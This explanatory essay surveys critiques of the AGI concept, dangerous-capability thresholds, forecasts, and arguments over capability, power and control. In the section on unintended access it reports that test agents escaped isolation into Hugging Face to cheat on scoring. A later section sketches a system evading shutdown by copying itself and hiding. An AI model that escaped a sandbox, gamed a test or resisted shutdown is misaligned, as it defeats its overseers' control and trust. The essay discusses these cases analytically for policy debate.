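An engineer knows that a lift will carry people up and down a shaft, so the engineer can test it by overloading it, cutting the power and checking that the brakes hold. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the AI research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that nobody can test AGI this way. Their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday.

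Engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to act in any environment has no such conditions. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper of the same title, Jaiswal (2025) quotes Gebru and Torres as calling today's systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". They also think the huge datasets behind these systems make developers less likely to document or understand what the data contains. They urge researchers to work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

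Gebru and Torres's argument is strong when a company calls a general AI model "safe" without saying for what, but weaker against claims about particular hazards. A company that makes a solvent can't list everything its customers will do with it, but it can find out whether the liquid catches fire and what dose is poisonous. Those tests don't show that the solvent is suitable for cleaning a baby's bottle. Similarly, a developer might find out whether a model can help someone write a computer worm and still know nothing about whether a hospital should use the model.

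### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI has made it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The 16 authors, from universities, non-profits and companies including Google and Hugging Face, describe six "traps".

| Trap | What goes wrong | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
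| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same word and assume they have the same goal | Media reports and marketing that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers who call a model's ability to link objects with their visual context evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" |
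| Goal Lottery | Money, fashion or luck determines the goal | Competing for the top score on popular benchmarks |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do | Papers that pursue "generality" without defining it, when it has at least eight meanings |
| Normalized Exclusion | Affected communities and experts in other fields have no say in the goals | The definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed between themselves |

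As a remedy, they propose that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals rather than one, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. For example, researchers could divide computing power more evenly among lines of research instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues consider the reply that AGI just needs a better definition. They accept that Google DeepMind's grid of levels avoids some of the traps, and they can't rule out that someone will do better. But they think people often want AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also expect people to keep projecting utopias and dystopias onto "intelligence" and "generality", however carefully researchers define AGI.

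The paper is more convincing about the traps than about how much talk of AGI contributes to them. It argues that such talk aggravates these problems but doesn't measure by how much. Researchers in every part of machine learning compete for benchmark scores, and they would probably keep doing so even if nobody used the term "AGI" again.

### Who benefits from the term

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are more interested in how the term benefits the people who use it. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they describe AGI as a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they say the term meanwhile helps technology executives attract billions in investment and avoid accountability. Their examples include Stargate, an AI infrastructure project that its backers announced alongside President Trump in January 2025. At the announcement, one backer,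 Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender also blame promises of AGI for helping to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House of Representatives had passed.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, from the same year, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's harm to the climate because he thought AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. Under this reasoning, a future benefit justifies present harm, and nobody has to explain how the benefit will come about.

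Vagueness helps with this sort of promise, but a precise definition can serve commercial interests too. Hanna and Bender themselves call the reported definition of AGI, based on $100 billion in profit, "much more well-defined" than the alternatives. It can be checked against the company's accounts, but it measures success entirely by what the company earns. So replacing "AGI" with something testable doesn't by itself answer their complaint.

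### The case that risk writers have conceded

Many people who worry about catastrophe now provide something much like what the critics asked for. Gebru and Torres wanted defined tasks with safety protocols, and dangerous-capability thresholds come close to that. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, called these the most common type of threshold in such policies. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* explains that thresholds are supposed to define "a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible", which closely matches the critics' request for specific goals.

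The complaints about the term "AGI" have converged as well. Hendrycks and Toner object that people use it for different things, which is the problem called the Illusion of Consensus. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues quote a 2024 description of AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes", and Bengio also called it "meaningless" two years later.

But Anthropic published its first policy with capability thresholds in 2023, before Gebru and Torres's paper came out, so the argument that dropping "AGI" concedes their critique depends on whether the two positions agree, rather than on whether the paper influenced the policy.

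Not everyone on the risk side agrees. MIRI, a research institute that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has not replaced the general concept with a list of tasks, so the ethics scholars can't claim a concession from it. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* criticises the developers' policies for not specifying how much risk remains after their safeguards, but still argues that if anyone creates artificial superintelligence, "the most likely outcome is disaster".

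### What thresholds concede

People who rely on thresholds concede most to the ethics critique on the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. A company can set one threshold for cyberattack and another for biological weapons without deciding whether a model is more intelligent than a person or another model. It only has to say what counts as better performance at each task. Critics of g, the general factor of intelligence, similarly recommend looking at a person's separate abilities rather than one number.

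Dropping AGI concedes only part of the critique, because someone can use separate thresholds and still believe that one underlying ability drives progress on all of them. Whether abilities rise together is partly a statistical question that the critics' objections to g don't settle for machines. Hendrycks also went back to a single AGI score within a year of proposing separate abilities as a basis for policy. But some risk writers had less to concede than critics might suppose, as *Unsocial Intelligence* notes that Bostrom denied that superintelligence requires "general" intelligence.

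Risk writers agree with Gebru and Torres that a useful safety test needs a defined task. But Gebru and Torres want the task to limit what developers build, whereas thresholds are usually used to test systems that developers have already built for almost any use. GPT-6 Astra is still a general model after its "critical" cyber rating, although the public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, which removes one use from an open-ended list. Gebru and Torres would start with a short list of permitted uses and test those. Developers who use thresholds reject that approach, and dropping the term "AGI" does not commit them to it.

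Thresholds have even less to do with the claim that AGI is a bad research goal. A threshold for dangerous cyber ability is a warning about something that might happen on the way to a goal, and a company can take the warning seriously without changing the goal, as OpenAI did with Astra. A specific ability could also replace AGI as the field's main goal. If every large company raced to automate AI research, that goal would be clearer than AGI, but a few companies would still have chosen the field's dominant goal.

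The two sides disagree most about who benefits. The AI Now Institute thinks that warnings of existential risk help the industry by portraying flawed AI systems as all-powerful and by encouraging an arms race with China. A threshold could have the same effect, because calling a model too dangerous to release in full is also a claim about how good it is. People who want thresholds can reply that a real one constrains the company, as when OpenAI delayed part of Astra's release for more testing. Both sides can be right, because a company may profit from a warning that is true. We can't tell from the company's motives whether its model can break into a well-protected network.

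### Why the critics might not celebrate

Replacing "AGI" with thresholds may leave the same priorities, and many of the same people and funders, in place under new names. Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Carlsmith all worked at Open Philanthropy when they wrote about transformative AI, PASTA and APS systems, so much of the new vocabulary came from a single funder. Gebru and Torres objected that the language of safety lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they build unsafe products and centralise power, and a company could keep doing this after it stopped saying "AGI".

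In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a measurable standard doesn't remove the disagreement about priorities. The best standard for assessing risk depends on which risks matter most, and someone worried about extinction will choose differently from someone worried about harms that AI already causes. People also tend to take a measurement for granted once institutions organise their work around it. The paper compares AI levels with the car industry's levels of driving automation, which were supposed to be a neutral vocabulary. Critics found that they promoted one vision of the future of transport, in which cars drive themselves.

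Capability thresholds are particularly bad at detecting discrimination, because it often comes from a lack of ability. Image recognition software from Google, Apple and Meta has mistaken Black people for gorillas, and Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues report that the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery. Software that makes this mistake is performing its task poorly, so the mistake wouldn't trigger a threshold for dangerous skill.

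Surveillance and job losses, by contrast, could get worse as AI becomes more capable. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI included advanced surveillance and the automation of most jobs, so task-based thresholds can cover these harms. Most developers' policies, however, concentrate on catastrophe. METR names the chip maker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere as exceptions that emphasise risks in particular fields. A threshold for automating jobs also would not detect the mistreatment of workers who help build AI, which is among the harms Gebru and Torres object to.

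Thresholds can be set for present harms. The 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring generally treated a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of adverse impact. That threshold applies to the results of a hiring procedure, so an incompetent AI system can fail it as easily as a capable one.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied similar concerns directly to a developer's thresholds. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh argued that this definition leaves out:

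- harm that several AI models cause together, when each is below the threshold on its own
- harm with a long chain of causes, such as misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions.

She also asked why the line should be at one number of deaths rather than another, and who has the authority to set it. A company that would benefit from less regulation could argue for a higher number. Since developers classify their own models, she wanted financial penalties for inaccurate classifications, and outside panels to help refine the criteria.

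Kasirzadeh called policies like this one an advance in managing catastrophic risk and proposed ways to improve them. But she also asked who chooses the numbers and which harms count, and ethics scholars had been asking the same questions about AGI. A company that replaces the term "AGI" with a threshold still has to answer them.

### Why a better definition doesn't remove the danger

Someone could accept the whole critique of AGI as a concept and still think that AI might kill a great many people. Similarly, doctors replaced "dropsy," an old name for swelling, with more specific diagnoses such as heart, kidney or liver failure, but this didn't show that patients with dropsy had been healthy.

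In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that standard definitions of "superintelligence" confuse the ability to learn with competence at tasks. He also argued that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research and development, a path that "does not rely on AGI agents". He criticised a general concept but still thought that an intelligence explosion, which many people feared, was possible.

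A more specific argument is harder to defend, because each part can fail separately. If careful tests showed that AI gave novices no useful help with pathogens, a writer could no longer fall back on the idea that a superior intelligence would find some way to cause harm. That is a gain for the ethics scholars, even if they haven't won the argument about catastrophe.

Gebru and Torres also make a historical argument, which task-based thresholds do not address. They trace the ambition to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven movements, which they abbreviate as "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that an obsession with IQ and other discriminatory attitudes persisted in these movements.

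The essayist Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that people can share some assumptions without sharing an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cost lives. Both expect AI to shape the future, much as American Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. An effective altruist can also worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than someone who doesn't.

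Brennan is right that a belief's origins can't show whether AI will be able to do something dangerous. They could still help explain which dangers attract money and attention, which is a large part of what Gebru and Torres want to know. Brennan's essay mostly answers Torres's other writing about these movements, and it doesn't address the argument about testing, which would be just as strong if AGI had no connection with eugenics.

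## The view that no capability threshold marks the danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to assume that what an AI system can do is the right thing to watch. Ethics scholars who ask for defined tasks and risk writers who name such tasks both make this assumption. In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in their newsletter, now called *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that AGI is not a milestone. The claim in its subtitle, "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", also rules out most of the terms people now use instead of AGI.

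They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody who saw the first explosion could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb soon helped to end a war. They expected people to disagree about whether a company had built AGI, and they thought an announcement that it had would give businesses and governments nothing in particular to do. The declarations about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fit this prediction. But OpenAI's cyber rating for the same model did lead to restrictions, so the argument against using AGI as a threshold may not apply to narrower ones.

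### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor use "capability" to mean the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and "power" to mean the ability to change the world outside the system. A model that can write a flawless payment instruction has the same capability whether or not a bank lets it send one, but its power depends on the accounts, tools, money and authority people give it.

They think people who warn about AGI often confuse the two. One of their examples is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His definition includes capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software. But it also includes ordering materials, directing experiments and acting on the internet, which an AI can do only if someone lets it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes, so no level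 of capability makes control impossible. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to avoid unsupervised AI, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary.

Carlsmith's argument already separates capability from power. His first premise is about what AI can do, and later ones are about whether people deploy it and whether it ends up with more power than humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give a reason to lower some of his probabilities, but they don't show that his premises are confused. Carlsmith also chose abilities that tend to bring power, such as hacking and persuasion, which makes the distinction harder to maintain. A system that was good enough at persuasion, for example, might talk an employee into giving it an account that its developer had withheld.

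### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no definition of AGI can do what people want from it, whether it is based on AI's effects, inner workings or behaviour in tests.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI that met this definition would matter a great deal, but they think the definition describes the state of the world as much as the AI. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should refuse, in which case the AI couldn't do the whole job however capable it was. Nobody could check whether a system met the definition until industries had spent years trying to use the system.

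Other researchers want to know whether a system reasons or understands causes as people do. They can't observe this directly, so they rely on behaviour, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if people mistake it for a human in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without having the qualities the tests were meant to detect. AI with uneven abilities could also transform the world long before it resembled a human mind.

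Most definitions refer to behaviour, usually benchmark scores, and developers can improve a score without making the system more useful. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives the example of AI passing the bar exam and points out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Most task-based thresholds also refer to behaviour in tests, so they share this problem to some degree. It is less serious when the test closely resembles the harm. For example, a model can find a real, previously unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, but passing the bar exam doesn't involve representing a client.

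### Slow diffusion

Even a useful ability takes time to spread. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's account with a legal example. A developer creates a new language model (invention), a company uses it to build a better tool for finding case law (innovation), and law firms widely adopt the tool (diffusion). Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

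Many economists have similar expectations. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked 69 economists to imagine that by 2030 AI could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that, under this assumption, the economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 61.9% to 59.3%. That fall is large by historical standards but small for AI this capable. The economists expect slow diffusion, but their forecasts could be wrong.

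The blogger Scott Alexander, who is more worried about AI, also expects a delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that the delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them, though he thinks AI has spread faster so far.

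Some evidence also suggests that abilities themselves improve gradually. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks, and collected more than 60,000 evaluations. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in particular kinds of work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. But an ability that improves gradually could still become dangerous once it passes a certain level.

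Also, slow diffusion protects people only from harms that require wide adoption. AI can't cause mass unemployment until many employers use it, but one attacker with a capable model might do serious damage while most companies are still deciding whether to buy it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes the technology normal. It warns against slowing defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

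### Forecasts about tasks and about jobs

The bar exam example suggests that doing a job involves more than doing well at its separate tasks. AI researchers seem to judge tasks and jobs differently when they make forecasts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth in a series of surveys, begun in 2016, of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys ask about two milestones, which AI Impacts defines on its wiki:

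- high-level machine intelligence: unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers
- full automation of labour: for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of every occupation being automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
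| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 2016 survey had the same pattern. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent thought an even chance of full automation of labour was 100 years away, while the combined forecast for machines doing every task was 45 years.

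These answers are strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task, they could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls the two questions "conceptually similar" and the 2016 answers about labour "strikingly later". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers behind the latest survey still aren't sure why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute.

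AI Impacts defined the full automation of occupations by what machines could be built to do, whether or not anyone used them. The gap therefore doesn't measure how long diffusion takes, and Narayanan and Kapoor can't use it as evidence for their claim that diffusion takes decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the question about occupations as including the time employers take to adopt AI, and says full automation requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have thought about adoption too, despite the definition, which is one possible explanation for the gap.

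The gap shows that forecasts can move by decades when the question changes from tasks to jobs. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so anyone who quotes 2042 as the date when AI will replace workers should explain why 2098 is wrong. The surveys can't show which group is closer to the truth. They also can't show whether jobs contain something that a list of tasks leaves out, or whether people just find it easier to picture a machine doing a task than holding a job.

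Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about human extinction got similar answers. The exact dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives only a few combinations of year and probability, and analysts use their judgment to fit a curve to these and to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded to the latest survey, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

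### What each threshold leaves out

If capability isn't enough for harm, then any threshold of the form "the model can do X" leaves something out. What it leaves out depends on the threshold:

- Before a model that can help with biological weapons causes a death, somebody has to want to use it that way, obtain materials, do practical work that the model can't do for them, and avoid being caught.
- PASTA would need laboratories, materials and money. People would have to let it run experiments, and companies would have to manufacture what it invented.
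- A model with a time horizon of one month does no damage until someone gives it a long project, with the necessary accounts and budget, and fails to notice what it is doing.
- Transformative AI needs nothing added, because a great change is already part of its definition.

Software vulnerabilities make a good test of the argument, because the same ability is useful to both defenders and attackers. Suppose that a model called Ferret can find and exploit serious flaws that nobody knew about. Its capability is the same in each of these situations:

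| Where Ferret works | What has to go wrong before it causes harm |
|---|---|
| At a bank, without network access; engineers give it code and check its findings | Someone leaks or misuses the list of flaws |
| At the bank, with network access and permission to change software; an engineer approves each change | Ferret proposes a harmful change and the engineer misses it |
| At the bank, with the same access and permission but no review | Ferret makes a harmful change |
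| On a criminal's computer, with network access | The victim's defences fail |

The bank's choices make a large difference, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Human review can also be weaker than it looks. If Ferret proposes 300 changes a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking a day's changes takes 25 hours, so one engineer who approves them all can't be reviewing them properly.

However, the criminal's victim never gave Ferret permission to do anything. A security flaw lets someone do something that a system's owner hasn't allowed, so the ability to exploit flaws can itself provide access. Ferret's power still depends on its environment, but that environment, which no single person designed, now includes every badly maintained computer Ferret can reach.

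The developer also can't be sure which of these situations each customer is in. A capability threshold is useful here for deciding when to start controlling access. OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra measured capability, but the subsequent restrictions limited power.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in at the time, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated environment. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý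 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Narayanan and Kapoor had published their essay 14 months before the incident. The incident is consistent with their view that an AI's power depends on how people design its environment, since better isolation might have prevented the attack. But they also claim that people can choose how much power to give AI, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen to give the agents this access. More capable agents are likely to find more of the mistakes in their environment, so isolation that is adequate for one model may not be for the next. The incident doesn't show that control is impossible, since the agents attacked one company and people later worked out what had happened.

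The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more pessimistic and sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

People may also deliberately give AI more power because they are competing. A company whose AI waits for approval at every step will usually work more slowly than a rival whose AI doesn't. Access grew with ability at Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* describes how staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files on their own. No single decision gave AI control of anything important, but each made the next one easier to justify. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that competitive dynamics were among the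 most severe of 24 AI risks in a survey of 272 experts published in June 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people are able to resist competitive pressure. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly agrees, although he thinks there is about a 50% chance of human extinction. SMARTmania reports him saying that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

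It is also unclear how much power Narayanan and Kapoor would accept giving to AI. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting that AI could take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple. If so, people could keep formal control of a company while AI made most of the chief executive's decisions.

### The exception for self-improving AI

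Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, because researchers also need computing power, money and real-world data, and tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong, and that the result might be sudden changes they otherwise don't expect, so they want early warning systems for it. They say that definitions of AGI don't capture recursive self-improvement, because AGI might arrive long before or after it.

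This exception is consistent with their argument about diffusion. An AI company that automates its own research uses the technology it develops. It already owns the computers, and it doesn't have to persuade thousands of other businesses to change how they work. It therefore avoids most of the steps that slow down other uses of AI, and new capabilities affect its work more directly.

The size of those effects is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Even when forecasters assumed that AI was better than human researchers at month-long projects, they put the probability at only 18%.

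Recursive self-improvement could also become as vague as AGI. When OpenAI published two pieces about it in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote, "I think it's their new AGI." In October the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35% thought this was between three and 25 years away. In the same poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The poll was small, but it suggests that an early warning system would have to specify what it was measuring, because researchers already disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has happened.

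## The view that a general concept is still needed

Some people would rather keep or repair a general concept than replace it with a list of abilities. They argue that a vague word can still describe the direction in which AI is heading, that people might lose control only of a system that combines many abilities, and that a list covers only the dangers someone has already imagined. A new term also doesn't always make an argument clearer, because researchers can disagree about whether AI already improves itself just as they can about whether AGI has arrived.

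### A vague destination

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving defended using a vague term by comparing it to driving toward the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago can head west without first choosing between San Francisco and San Jose.

An earlier forum post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, makes a similar comparison with a holiday in New York. From far away, the travellers all know roughly where to go, but as they get closer they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and eventually which theatre and which seats. The post concludes that AGI must be close because people argue so much about whether it is already here. A reader replied in the comments that disagreement about the second coming would then show that it was upon us. This is a good reply, because people also disagree about words that never had a clear meaning, and ethics scholars say AGI is one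 of them.

Like Toner's "fuzzy cloud", these comparisons mainly justify how people used the word "AGI" when it was still far off. A company that has promised to add safeguards at a certain point needs to know when it has reached that point. AI's abilities also advance unevenly. Some have already reached the level associated with AGI while others are still well short of it, so "how far away are we?" has no single answer.

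### Many abilities in one system

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes reading the letters A, G and I as three separate properties:

- autonomy: how independently a system acts
- generality: how wide a range of tasks it can do, and how well it adapts to new ones
- intelligence: how competent it is at cognitive tasks.

Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are high in intelligence, generality and autonomy, a combination that he said in March 2025 was unique to humans. A Go program is highly intelligent in his sense but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but has little autonomy. He wants strict liability for developers who build systems high in all three, and legal protection for those who build more limited ones.

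The combination matters because a system with many abilities can use one when another fails. For example, a system trying to keep running after its operators decide to shut it down might have to notice the decision, copy itself to another computer, pay for that computer and avoid suspicion for weeks. A system that is excellent at hacking would still fail if it couldn't plan, as would an excellent planner without network access.

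Separate tests could miss the point at which such a plan becomes feasible. Aguirre notes that if a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a system needs to be about 97% reliable at each step to succeed half the time. At 90%, it would succeed only 12% of the time. A system that improved from 90% to 97% at everything would therefore more than quadruple its chance of completing the plan, but it would not reach a 98% threshold on any separate test. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that mistakes can't be corrected. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would need less reliability at each step. Kasirzadeh worried that several models could do harm together even if each is below a threshold, and several abilities in one model can combine in the same way.

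This is a good argument against testing abilities only one at a time, but a weaker one for AGI, because a list of task thresholds can include combinations of abilities. Carlsmith defines APS systems by a combination of skills that give power, planning and strategic awareness, and a developer can test a whole chain of steps as one task. Aguirre's triple also can't be the only warning sign, because a narrow system that designed pathogens on request would be low in both autonomy and generality.

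Aguirre himself rejects the idea of a "human level" of intelligence, since people differ enormously and AI is far above them at some tasks and below them at others. His definition of full AGI avoids this problem by requiring a system to match or beat top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which he admits no human can do. He doesn't say how much autonomy counts as "high", so anyone using the three properties as a threshold would still have to choose a level and a test for each.

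### Dangers nobody has listed

Aguirre's other reason for watching generality is that it makes AI harder to predict. A strong chess program makes moves that its programmers couldn't have foreseen, but it only plays chess. People may not be able to predict even what kinds of things a general system can do. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired many abilities they neither predicted nor intended. If the next dangerous ability is also a surprise, no list written beforehand will include it.

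British drug law had a similar problem. It banned recreational drugs largely by listing them, and chemists responded by selling slightly different ones. In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of psychoactive substances in general, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. The general ban also covers drugs invented later, but somebody still has to decide what counts as psychoactive.

A general concept can give a company a reason to be careful with a system whose abilities it doesn't fully know, but the company's testers can't use it to work out what to look for. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) accept that nobody can list every task a sufficiently general system could do, and suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks.

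A general measure could help if AI abilities tend to improve together, because a jump in the overall score would be a reason to look for new dangers. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies that found many AI abilities to be highly correlated with the computing power used in a model's initial training. This is probably the best evidence for keeping a general concept, although abilities can rise together on average while a few hardly change.

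### Grading skill and breadth

In the Google DeepMind grid, by Morris and colleagues, a system's overall level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, not a sum of its scores. For each task, testers compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") at the 99th. ChatGPT rated only "Emerging" overall in 2023 because it was not yet "Competent" at most tasks, although it had reached that level at short essays and simple programming.

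Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the grid's simple split between narrow and general systems. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes graded levels of generality instead.

The rule about most tasks means that a system's best abilities have no effect on its overall level. A model could be better than any human at chemistry and still count as "Emerging" because it was poor at nearly everything else. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning, and they recommend that developers publish a system's mix of levels as well as its overall level. But a developer that follows this advice will be assessing chemistry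 separately, as a task-based threshold would require.

"Levels of AGI" treats autonomy separately, with six levels that run from no AI, through AI as a tool or consultant, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people choose which level to use. This separation is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, and it is the main difference from Aguirre, who makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Someone whose main fear is loss of control has a reason to prefer Aguirre's definition, since a system could reach a high level on the Google DeepMind grid while a person approved everything it did.

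### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* takes its structure from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests are related. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, and testers assess each domain with tasks like those in tests for people. To test long-term memory storage, for example, a tester might ask the model about a conversation they had yesterday.

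| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but scores in three of the ten domains didn't improve. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these figures describe, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the published domain scores in November 2026.

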